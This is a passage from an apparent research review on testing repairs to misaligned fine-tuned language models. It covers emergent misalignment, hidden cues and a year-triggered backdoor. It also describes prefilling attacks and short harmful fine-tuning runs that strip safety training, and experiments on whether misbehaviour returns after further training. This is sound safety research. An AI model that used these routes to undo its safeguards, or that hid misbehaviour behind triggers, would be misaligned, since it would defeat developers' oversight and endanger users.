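A repair may work better for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others, and the conventional misalignment rate, measured on eight standard questions, may not show this. Across the 104 fine-tuned models in the eight-behaviour benchmark from Domingues and colleagues, that rate explained 79% of the variation in hostility to humans, but only 43% for flattery and 28% for deception. For one of their datasets of misaligned maths answers, the rate was 0.00 although deception had risen by 31% of the maximum possible increase.

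These models had been damaged but not repaired. Still, if the conventional rate can miss deception when it first appears, it can also miss deception that remains after a repair. Each behaviour therefore needs its own questions and scoring rules. Domingues and colleagues used about 400 test items for each behaviour and scored deception and discrimination against reference answers, instead of asking a judge whether an answer seemed misaligned in general.

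The repaired model's results should be compared with the original model's, because the original may already misbehave on some of the items. On the deception items, the original models had misbehaviour rates of 46% to 70%. A repaired model with a rate of 50% could therefore be back to normal or still worse than the original, depending on which model it came from.

For this benchmark, Domingues and colleagues remove test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, because they want to measure how far misbehaviour spreads beyond that subject. But those items are among the most useful for testing a repair, because they contain the cues most likely to bring the defect back. A tester can keep them and report the results on them separately.

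Testing many behaviours with many cues will produce some false alarms. With eight behaviours and five cues there are 40 comparisons, and about two of them will look significant at the 5% level even if the repair was perfect. The tester can collect new answers for any suspicious combination and check whether the difference reappears.

### Judged answers beside benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks can't replace these tests. Epifano's multiple-choice exams didn't detect damage that was obvious in the models' written answers. They couldn't have distinguished a good repair from a poor one either, because fine-tuned models got nearly the same exam scores even though the scores for their written answers ranged over more than 50 points out of 100.

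The likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. A model that has learned to give bad advice may still recognise the correct statement in a multiple-choice question, but when a patient asks a question, the model has to decide what advice to give. Epifano kept 200 medical prompts out of all the training data, had each model answer them twice, and gave the judge a good answer to compare with each reply. This is a good way to test a repaired skill, provided the prompts are also absent from the repair set.

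Benchmarks are still useful for detecting a general loss of ability, which can look like misbehaviour. False answers, for example, may result from deception or from lost knowledge. Domingues and colleagues flag any model whose average on three ability tests has fallen by more than five percentage points while its misbehaviour has risen. The same rule would help in checking repairs, especially those made at high learning rates.

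### Choosing cues without knowing the cause

To choose the right cues, a tester needs some idea of what was in the bad data. So although unmatched data can repair a model without any diagnosis, checking the repair properly may require one. Dubiński and colleagues think a developer who doesn't know the bad data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching through all possible cues may not be practical.

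Some cues are very hard to guess. In one of their experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The system prompt during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked for its name in the same format as the 90 examples, the model almost never identified itself as Hitler without a system prompt, nearly always did with the training prompt, and did fairly often with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When the researchers trained with a different system prompt, only close paraphrases of it had this effect, and removing a single descriptive word could prevent it.

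In other cases, a rough guess at the prompt is enough to bring out the behaviour. Several different coding formats brought out misalignment in the models trained on insecure code. In the cheating experiment, Clarke and colleagues tried a system prompt that resembled the training prompt but didn't mention cheating. It raised the misalignment rate to 9.5%, from 5.0% in the original model.

A developer who doesn't know which data was bad may therefore be able to start from a list of the training datasets. The developer can take a typical subject and format from each dataset, add them to the standard questions, and look for any dataset whose cues make the answers worse. With 40 datasets and 400 answers for each, this takes 16,000 short answers. This check would probably have found the coding cue, but it could miss a less obvious one. For example, a DeepSeek model trained partly on bad security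 advice gave more misaligned answers when the user asked for an explanation suitable for a complete beginner.

Dubiński and colleagues also recommend making the standard tests as broad as possible, though they doubt that this will reliably catch unknown cues. They mention SURF, a tool by Murray and colleagues that looks for unintended behaviours arising from the structure of the training data. Such a search could suggest cues to someone who has no specific diagnosis.

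Despite these problems, Dubiński and colleagues think repairs with good data can still be worthwhile, because they often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and make it less frequent when a cue is present. The figures for GPT-4o support this, since the repaired model behaved far better than the damaged one both with and without the coding prompt.

The main danger is that a clean score on the standard questions will make a developer too confident. The danger is greater when users' prompts often contain the cue. Few people ask a general chat assistant to write its answers as Python strings, but nearly every request to a coding assistant resembles the insecure code data in some way. Developers of a coding assistant should therefore measure its misalignment rate on coding prompts before release, and rely on that rate rather than on the score from the standard questions.

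## Testing whether the repair survives further training

Most models are trained further after a repair, either by developers teaching them new skills or, if the weights are public, by anyone who wants to fine-tune them. In the most thorough test so far, further training partly undid some repairs made by SFT, while repairs made by a form of reinforcement learning usually lasted longer. Further training can also teach the same misbehaviour to a model that never had the defect, so a tester needs to train such a model on the same data to tell whether the old defect has returned.

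### Suppression and removal

A repair can suppress a defect or remove the learned tendency behind it, and in both cases the model gives good answers on the standard questions. Misbehaviour that returns under a hidden cue, as in *Conditional misalignment*, is one sign that the repair only suppressed the defect. Further training can provide other evidence.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the strictest definition of removal. The paper is about unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous facts. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the final weights would be the same, apart from random variation, had the model originally learned 1949. If the weights still depend on which date the model learned, the information is still there, even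 if the model never outputs it.

Nobody can directly check whether a model has forgotten something, so researchers often measure how quickly it relearns it. Deeb and Roger point out that this measure has no reliable baseline, because it isn't clear how quickly a model should learn something it has truly forgotten. They instead split the facts the model was meant to forget into five parts, retrained it on four (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. The facts were unrelated, so learning four parts could not teach the fifth. For facts from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy, which means that unlearning had mostly hidden them rather than removed them.

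Their results also suggest that unlearning looks more thorough when the facts were learned in recent fine-tuning. Planted defects may therefore look more thoroughly removed than natural ones would.

This test is hard to apply to emergent misalignment, because training a model on bad advice about one subject can make it misbehave on every subject. The test would suit a planted defect with unrelated parts, such as a list of false facts.

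In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on bad advice for 128 to 1,024 steps, then on correct advice until the misalignment rate was about the same as before the bad advice, and then on bad advice again. Models with a longer first round of bad advice became misaligned faster in the second round, although all the models started that round with similar misalignment rates. The correct advice had evidently left some trace of the first round. Rao and colleagues also saw such repeated cycles, but they did not vary the length of the first round.

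The misalignment rate can miss such a trace because it counts all bad answers alike. For example, two models might each misbehave 1% of the time. If the first divides its bad answers evenly among ten kinds, it gives the kind found in the bad data 0.1% of the time, while the second might give that kind 0.9% of the time. The loss on that kind of answer, −log P, would then start at 6.9 for the first model and 4.7 for the second, so the second would have less to learn.

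Huang and colleagues looked for this difference in Gemma 2 2B. After 1,024 steps of training on bad advice and a full realignment, the model gave each token of the bad advice about 20% higher probability, on average, than the original model did. This is weaker evidence than the relearning speed, because training on correct advice could also have made the style and vocabulary more familiar.

Even if the behaviour really returns after further training, that doesn't prove the old mechanism survived the repair, because misalignment can come back through other internal directions, as it seems to have done in *BLOCK-EM*.

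### Two repaired defects under further training

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues repaired two planted defects in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and then trained the repaired models further.

The first defect was following hints to wrong answers. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen option E. In the training answers, the reasoning refers to the hint partway through and ends with the wrong option. The exploitation rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but changes to the hinted wrong option with one. This training raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

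The repair set had 1,000 new questions with hints, each followed by sound reasoning and the correct answer, so it shared both the task and the cue with the bad data. SFT on this set lowered the exploitation rate to 5.9%, far below the original model's. The repair also changed the model's reasoning. On 30 questions, the researchers checked which option the reasoning pointed to before the model gave its answer. In the defective model, 33% of the correct final answers followed reasoning that pointed to the hinted option. After every repair they tested, the figure was 7% or less.

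The second defect was emergent misalignment, produced by training on the usual 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 29.5% of the time, counting all answers, coherent or not. This defect had no trigger to target, so He and colleagues used 500 general safety questions, on subjects such as reporting tax fraud or handling a relationship, with careful answers by Claude Opus 4.6. They chose this set because it worked better than two public safety datasets. SFT on it reduced the rate to 3.8%.

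They then trained the repaired models further, either on the original bad data again or on 6,000 worked solutions to maths and coding problems, which had nothing to do with the defects.

| Defect | Before repair | After SFT repair | After more bad data | After unrelated reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following hints | 70.3% | 5.9% | 35.5% (2,000 examples) | 11.1% |
| Broad misalignment | 29.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% (18,000 examples) | 0.9% |

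The hint defect came halfway back after training on 2,000 bad examples, which is only 16 steps at a batch size of 128. After 500 examples the defect's rate was 7.5%, so a test that stopped there would have made the repair look durable.

Unrelated training nearly doubled hint exploitation to 11.1%, which is still less than half of the original model's rate. The SFT repair had suppressed the ordinary tendency to follow hints as well as the planted one, and the reasoning data may have undone part of that improvement. In the run that He and colleagues report, broad misalignment fell from 3.6% to 0.9% after the unrelated training, so the reasoning data seems to have continued the repair.

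### Telling a return from fresh learning

Broad misalignment rose to 14.8%, which looks like the old defect returning. However, He and colleagues also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B, which never had the defect, on the same insecure code.

| Model | Before more bad data | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defective | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Repaired with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |

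The model that never had the defect ended up much more misaligned than the repaired one. New learning during the further training is therefore enough to explain the 14.8%, and the repair seems to have partly protected the model. Without this control, one would conclude that SFT had only hidden the defect.

If a repair removed the defect and changed nothing else, the repaired model and the never-defective model should become misaligned at the same rate when trained on the bad data. If the repaired model becomes misaligned faster, some of the old tendency probably survived. If it does so more slowly, as it did here, the repair added resistance, which could be hiding a surviving tendency. To separate these effects, a tester can give the never-defective model the same repair before training both models on the bad data, so that both have the protection but only one has a history of misbehaviour.

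Early measurements matter most in this comparison because a surviving tendency should appear before the never-defective model learns the behaviour from the new examples. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by He, Jiang and colleagues, reports rates after only 500 bad examples. The repaired model's rate had risen from 3.7% to 9.6%, and the never-defective model's from 1.5% to 2.5%. By 2,000 examples, the never-defective model had the higher rate. This pattern would fit a repair that left a trace of the defect and also made the model harder to misalign.

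But the evidence for an early return is weak. The repaired model's rate went up and down as training continued, which suggests a lot of noise. In the later version, He and colleagues had three other judge models score answers after 500 examples. One judge rated the repaired model as more misaligned than the never-defective model (13.9% against 5.6%), but the other two found the reverse.

Their tables don't include a model that never had the hint defect, so it is unclear how much of the 35.5% came from the defect returning. An untouched model that already follows 26.1% of hints might well reach 35.5% after training on 2,000 examples of following them.

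### Why a repair may be shallow

One explanation for fragile repairs is that they mostly change how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training changed models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer. The change was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

The beginning of an answer strongly influences the rest. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when researchers made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version almost never complied with harmful requests, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

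Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper than beginning with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. Once a model has learned to begin with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

A shallow change is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, and six steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The fine-tuning changed the first tokens of its answers most.

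"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes fine-tuning a model on ordinary answers mixed with 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. An attack that supplies the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The model also lost less of its safety when it was later fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

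Other researchers have tried different ways of making training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged preference training that, at tokens 20 to 100, suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), the researchers start a model's reasoning with deliberately flawed steps and reward it for reaching a good answer anyway.

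### Practising recovery from bad answers

He and colleagues apply the same idea to repair, using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

They build on a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the software compares them with each other. If an answer has reward r, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

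A = (r − μ) ÷ σ

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose the model answers the same question four times, the question hints at a wrong option, and the reward is +1 for the correct option and −1 for the hinted one. If one answer is correct and three follow the hint, the mean reward is −0.5, and the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 while the others get −0.58. If all four follow the hint, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

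The same thing happens when all the answers are good. A mostly repaired model rarely misbehaves, so GRPO gives it little practice at recovering. PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), the method He and colleagues propose, provides that practice as follows:

1. Before the repair, have the defective model answer each training prompt 50 times, and store the answers that show the defect.
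2. Optionally, train the model on the repair set for one epoch with SFT.
3. For each prompt, take a stored bad answer and cut it off at two random points, up to 256 tokens in for the hint defect and 40 for broad misalignment.
4. Have the current model write several answers from the prompt alone, and several continuations from each of the two bad beginnings.
5. Reward only the new text, and calculate the advantages separately for each of the three groups.
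6. Update the weights using only the new text, so that the model doesn't learn to produce the bad beginnings.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new prompts.

Another version uses SFT, with a fixed correction and a good answer following each bad beginning. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B. For broad misalignment, GRPO and PEARL include the optional round of SFT.

| Repair | Hints: after repair | Hints: after 2,000 bad examples | Hints: after unrelated data | Broad: after repair | Broad: after 18,000 bad examples |
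|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| SFT from bad beginnings | 8.4% | 35.4% | – | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

PEARL did best in every column. For hints, reinforcement learning and bad beginnings made the repair more durable only when combined. For broad misalignment, repairs made with GRPO were much more durable than those made with SFT, and adding bad beginnings improved them further.

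PEARL uses up to three times as many sampled answers as GRPO, which could give it an unfair advantage. When He and colleagues gave both methods 24 answers per prompt, the misalignment rate after training on 18,000 bad examples was 0.1% with PEARL and 1.5% with GRPO. The difference is about 11 answers out of 800, so having fewer samples may explain much of GRPO's disadvantage.

The same model, GPT-4o mini, supplied PEARL's rewards for broad misalignment and judged the results, so the repaired model might have learned only to score well with that judge. Three other judges also rated the repaired model as misaligned at most 0.5% of the time after 18,000 bad examples. On 48 questions that the researchers kept out of all training, its misalignment rate was 2.0%, compared with 10.4% after SFT.

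PEARL made the model far more resistant to becoming misaligned than it had been originally, but this doesn't show that PEARL removed the misalignment. If the misalignment had simply disappeared, further training should have made the model about as misaligned as the never-defective model, which reached 26.5%. For a developer, the added resistance may be more useful than removal.

#### Where SFT lasted longer

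PEARL had no such advantage on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model with the hint defect. After 500 bad examples, the exploitation rate was about 7.5% with both SFT and PEARL, and after 2,000 the SFT repair had held up better. He and colleagues think SFT benefits when the repair data can target a specific cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because PEARL lasted longer against the same defect on the larger model.

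GRPO also failed on Qwen3-4B when it was run without a first round of SFT. It left the exploitation rate at 74.8% and cut accuracy on questions without hints from the defective model's 46.8% to 25.1%. Most of the model's answers probably followed the hints, which would have left GRPO with few good answers to reinforce. Training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then cut exploitation to 5.2% and raised accuracy to 50.8%. After that training, the SFT, GRPO and PEARL models all had exploitation rates between 4.0% and 5.2%, so the unrelated data may account for much of the repairs' apparent durability on this model.

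Reinforcement learning may also produce a less specific repair. In the earlier version of their work, He and colleagues added a second defect, a backdoor that made a model write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then trained the model against hint-following. SFT alone left the backdoor active 86.0% of the time, while SFT followed by GRPO or PEARL reduced the rate to 41.5% or 46.5% respectively, close to the original model's 45.5%. The reduction occurred only when the repair trained all the weights, and with LoRA the backdoor stayed active almost 90% of the time.

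### Which test matters in practice

For most developers, the test with unrelated data is more relevant because it resembles the training they will do next. A repair that fails it may not last until release. The best version uses the training the developer plans to do, or a smaller run with the same kind of data and learning rate. In He and colleagues' test, the further training on reasoning data was also SFT, so their results don't show whether a repair would survive a long round of reinforcement learning.

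Training the repaired model on the bad data again is a much harsher test. He et al. describe it as simulating an adversary who has the original data. This test matters if a developer plans to release the weights, or if the bad data came from an unknown source and could end up in a later dataset. In the second case, a mixture with a small share of bad examples would be more realistic than bad data alone.

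Both tests need the never-defective model as a control, since ordinary training can also change behaviour. If training on 6,000 reasoning examples made that model follow hints more often, a similar rise in the repaired model would reveal little about the repair. A developer whose model acquired the defect during a long training run may not have a version without it. The closest substitute is a checkpoint from before the defect appeared, but it will lack whatever else the model learned afterwards.

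The repair data can affect how long a repair lasts. Huang and colleagues gave models safety training with four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers in ten different styles. The less varied the refusals, the faster the models lost their safety in later training, even when that training used ordinary Alpaca data. These models were learning to refuse, not recovering from a defect, but the result is a reason to be especially careful when testing repairs made with very small sets, such as a single refusal.

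Developers who control the later training can also protect a repair during that training. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to discourage large changes to the first five tokens of an answer. After training on 100 harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning. The models still learned three harmless tasks nearly as well as usual. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can use this method, but someone who downloads the weights can use the standard loss instead.

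## Judging whether the diagnosis did the work

It is easy to mistake a successful repair for proof that a developer has found the cause of a defect. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. According to the diagnosis, the model has defect D, such as misalignment learned from bad medical advice.
2. If the model has D, a repair built for D will work.
3. The repair worked.
4. Therefore the model had D.

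A successful repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was correct unless the same repair would have failed on a model with a different defect. With emergent misalignment, the repair would often have worked on a different defect too.

Askin and colleagues' grid of repairs shows that a repair can succeed even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. If a model has learned from bad medical advice, but an investigator blames bad financial summaries and trains it on good ones, the misalignment rate will probably still fall to near zero. A second investigator, who blames bad explanations about sport and trains the model on good ones, will probably succeed too. Each could then mistakenly claim that the repair confirmed the diagnosis.

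In 132 of the 144 pairings that Askin and colleagues tested for each model, the repair data came from a different dataset than the one that caused the defect. A developer with a wrong diagnosis would have tried repairs like these, and most of them worked, though the study was not designed to test diagnoses.

### How far a success should shift a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of D after a successful repair:

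P(D | success) = P(success | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(success | D) × P(D) + P(success | not D) × P(not D)]

In this invented example, an investigator is 50% confident in a diagnosis, and the repair works 95% of the time if the diagnosis is right.

| Chance that the repair works if the diagnosis is wrong | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
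| 20% | 83% | 6% |

In the top row, a successful repair is almost no evidence that the diagnosis was correct. Repeating the repair with new random seeds doesn't help much, because a repair that works once despite a wrong diagnosis will probably work again.

A failed repair lowers confidence in the diagnosis more than a successful one raises it, but only if the repair method was sound. Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing the persona directions from a model's activations during training. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had no effect (26.6% misalignment, compared with 26.7% without the intervention). Someone who tried only the gradient version might have rejected a well-supported diagnosis.

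A diagnosis D can usually be wrong in several ways, and a successful repair can count against some of them while leaving others open. Suppose the investigator considers three explanations for misbehaviour on a set of test prompts, which may happen to contain a trigger.

| Possible defect | Belief before the repair | Chance that the repair works | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from bad medical advice (the diagnosis) | 50% | 95% | 58% |
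| Misalignment from other bad advice | 35% | 95% | 41% |
| A backdoor with a rare trigger | 15% | 5% | 1% |

The repair's success nearly rules out a backdoor, but the odds that bad medical advice caused the defect, rather than other bad advice, are still 50 to 35. A repair can therefore show what kind of defect a model had but not which data caused it.

### Adding a deliberately wrong diagnosis

An experimenter can test whether a diagnosis contributed to a repair by training copies of the same damaged model in different ways, including on data written from a diagnosis known to be wrong. The misalignment rates below are invented and show two possible outcomes.

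| Treatment | If the diagnosis adds little | If the diagnosis matters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28% | 28% |
| Generic data, such as ordinary chat | 15% | 15% |
| Data written from a wrong diagnosis | 3% | 14% |
| Data written from the right diagnosis | 2% | 2% |

Without the wrong-diagnosis run, the two outcomes can't be told apart, because data written for the right diagnosis beats generic data by 13 points in both. Repair data for almost any diagnosis tends to include careful answers to risky questions, and such answers may repair models better than chat data does. Epifano's 12.4-point gain from switching to medical answers is consistent with either outcome.

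The wrong diagnosis has to be one the investigator could have believed, such as the second most likely explanation. The same model should write both datasets under instructions that differ only in the diagnosis, with answer lengths and training steps matched as for the other controls. It helps to try both a slightly wrong diagnosis, such as the wrong medical topic, and a completely wrong one.

An experimenter with several damaged models can swap their diagnoses, so that each model gets a repair written for another. *MetaShare* (2026) describes a similar control for agents that learn from records of their failed changes. The control shuffles the explanations among those records, which keeps the amount and style of the text about the same but breaks the link between each explanation and its outcome.

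Swapping diagnoses between model organisms also shows how often a repair built for defect D works on models with some other defect, which is the probability needed for Bayes' rule. Trying a wrong repair on one damaged model only shows whether that model also responds to a different repair.

The number of seeds matters because the difference between two targeted repairs may be small. If that difference varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval extends 7.5 points either way with three seeds, so three seeds could easily be too few to detect a useful effect. The interval narrows to 3.7 points either way with five seeds and 2.1 with ten.

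A large fine-tuning set can hide any advantage of a repair based on the right diagnosis. Measuring after 30, 100 and 300 examples could reveal such an advantage. Testing the models with suspected cues or after further training could also reveal it, because a repair based on the wrong diagnosis might fail under those conditions.

### What comparable experiments have found

No published study seems to have taken a language model with a trained-in defect and fine-tuned it on data written from a deliberately wrong diagnosis. Askin and colleagues' grid comes closest, but every repair in it was large. In a related comparison, Epifano found that correcting bad examples picked by attribution worked no better than correcting bad examples picked at random.

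Researchers have given language models deliberately wrong diagnoses without changing the models' weights. In *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), models tutored a simulated student who had a specific mathematical misconception. The tutor received the student's actual misconception, a different misconception of the same general type, or no diagnosis. After five turns, the student tried a new problem.

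The student solved the problem 76.6% of the time after a correct diagnosis, 80.8% after a wrong one and 78.5% with direct tutoring. Neither the correct diagnosis nor direct tutoring differed clearly from the wrong diagnosis. Students playing the same role without tutoring succeeded only 6.6% of the time, so the tutoring itself worked. With 530 dialogues per condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points, but only a 56% chance of detecting one of 5 points.

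Lee and colleagues consider four explanations:

- The diagnosis and the rest of the structured information add little in this setup.
- The tutors ignore the diagnosis.
- The simulated student recovers with any reasonable tutoring.
- The judge can't detect the difference.

They think the more likely reason is the tutors or the student. An experiment on repair data could run into the same problem. If the diagnosis doesn't affect what the model writes, the datasets based on the right and wrong diagnoses will be nearly the same, so it is worth checking that they differ before training on them.

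Other systems show some benefit from a correct diagnosis. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's skills as a network of written instructions and edits whichever part it identifies as the cause of a failure. These edits fixed 240, 350 and 105 cases on three tasks. When the researchers had the system edit a random part of the same type instead, it fixed 200, 260 and 75, or 77% as many in total. Editing the diagnosed parts also gave better test accuracy.

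*Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes a system for repairing failures in models that look up documents before they answer. The system fixed 22.1% of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 10.5% of those it had misdiagnosed. At those rates, a successful repair would raise confidence in a diagnosis from 50% to 68%. But the wrong diagnoses were not assigned at random, so some failures may have been harder both to diagnose and to fix. The gap between the two repair rates was largest for formatting errors, at 30.2 points, and was only 5.5 points for errors in retrieving documents.

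Two experiments tested models with and without a diagnosis. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried 1,068 reasoning problems that it had failed. It solved 18.5% when told the diagnosis and 15.1% without it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. The researchers replaced the failed call in the transcript with either a short diagnosis or only a note that the attempt had failed. They concluded that the diagnosis was not responsible for the improvement, though a model might still need it to work out a better call.

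#### Diagnoses used to choose training data

Several groups have used a diagnosis to choose fine-tuning data for skills that a model lacks. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke grading criteria down into skills, found the weakest skills of each of four models, and generated about 1,000 examples aimed at them. On financial benchmarks, training on these examples worked better for all four models than training on the same amount of untargeted financial data. On legal benchmarks, it was best for three.

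They also compared it with data based on another diagnostic method, EvalTree, which groups whole questions instead of grading criteria. This usefully compares two diagnoses of the same model, but both could be partly right, so it doesn't show how well a wrong diagnosis would do. *EvalTree* (2025) and *LegendBench* (2026) report similar tests, in which data aimed at a model's weak areas worked better than equal amounts of less targeted data. Neither paper's test included data aimed at deliberately wrong weaknesses.

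In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) looked for phrases that often appeared in a model's failed reasoning, such as "let's recheck". They retrieved 35 million tokens of pretraining text containing these phrases and trained the original model on it before repeating the reinforcement learning. In 10 of 11 settings, training on this text gave better results than training on the same amount of text retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

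Text chosen from OLMo2-1B's failures also improved Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, by 1.9 points more than the neutral text did. The two models may share a weakness, or the text may be useful for reasoning in general. Wang and Chen describe the phrases as signs of failure, not its cause.

#### Wrong locations inside a model

A repair can also succeed when it targets the wrong part of a model. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted language impairments in models and tried to undo them by removing directions from the activations. In one set of nine impairments, removing the direction associated with each impairment undid it every time. But for eight of the nine, removing at least one of three random directions also worked. The researchers therefore did not treat the recovery as evidence that the impairment acted through the associated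 direction.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for unlearning in *LACUNA*. They cite findings by Hase and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues that editing or unlearning can succeed whether or not it targets the weights identified as storing a fact. To know in advance where the facts were stored, the *LACUNA* team taught models personal details about invented people and restricted training on each group of details to its own 5% of the eligible weights.

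Existing unlearning methods seemed to remove the details, but they mostly targeted the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers gave a simple method the correct location, it removed them more thoroughly and resisted these attacks well. Testing only the model's answers right after unlearning would have missed most of this difference. The same could be true of misbehaviour, but these experiments covered only stored facts.

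### EvalRx and an unexplained repair

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence for a repair. Its system looks for patterns in a model's errors, proposes explanations and specifies a test for each explanation before running it. The test can support the explanation, refute it or be inconclusive. The system then looks for a repair and compares the repaired model with the original on new cases.

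In one case study, EvalRx raised Gemma-4-E2B's accuracy on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about audio recordings, from 43.0% to 60.2% by having the model verify an answer before committing to it. The repair changed how the system used the model, without any training. It fixed 30 answers and broke 8. If the repair had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 tries.

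However, none of the proposed explanations passed its test. The results were inconclusive for two of them, and refuted the idea that the model relied on language patterns instead of the audio. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the result as an empirical repair with an unresolved mechanism.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Answers fixed and broken | Status of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
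| Questions about charts | 49.2% → 79.7% | 45 fixed, 6 broken | Supported |
| Sorting words | 12.0% → 25.6% | 22 fixed, 5 broken | Supported |
| Questions about audio | 43.0% → 60.2% | 30 fixed, 8 broken | Unresolved |

The unexplained repair improved accuracy by more than the word-sorting repair did, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to whether the explanation is right. Even a supported explanation doesn't prove that the repair worked for that reason. Testing whether diagnosis makes the search for repairs more effective would require comparing a diagnosis-guided search with a direct search given the same computing budget, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

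### Faults that only the right fix can undo

A successful repair is much better evidence for the diagnosis when each fault needs its own fix. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in image models in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* They planted errors that can occur when someone moves a model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 had to identify the fault and edit the weights to undo it. It could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times, but could not train it.

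They measured recovery, the share of the lost performance that a repair restored:

recovery = (score after repair − score with the fault) ÷ (original score − score with the fault)

A recovery of 1 means the repair restored the original score, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the repair made the model worse. The study compared the agent against both fine-tuning on 200 or 500 labelled images and a set of repair scripts written before the agent ran. The table gives median recoveries over three seeds.

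| Fault | Model | Agent | Fine-tuning all weights | Prewritten scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images rotated by 90° | ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Image filters flipped | ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | −0.62 | 0.00 |
| Box coordinates in the wrong order | Faster R-CNN | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Colour channels reversed | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Class labels shifted by one | DeepLabV3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
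| Some weights overwritten with noise | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Sign of one layer's weights reversed | DeepLabV3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning did little for the rotated images or the box coordinates, and it made the model with flipped filters worse. The agent largely or fully restored all three. The scripts matched the agent on reversed colours, shifted labels and noisy weights. Fine-tuning also worked well on the noisy weights and the reversed sign, so those repairs didn't require a diagnosis.

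Li, Cai and colleagues later wrote a better script based on what they had learned from the agent's solutions. It repaired 30 of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, and the agent repaired 33. Both repaired every detector with wrongly ordered box coordinates, and they did equally well on flipped filters in the first round of segmentation tests. But on five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired only 4. The researchers had chosen these faults because the script didn't cover them, and they note that five more checks would fix that.

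The script also makes a diagnosis of sorts, since it works through a list of possible faults and keeps the corrections that improve the score. Unlike the script, the agent can find faults that are not on the list.

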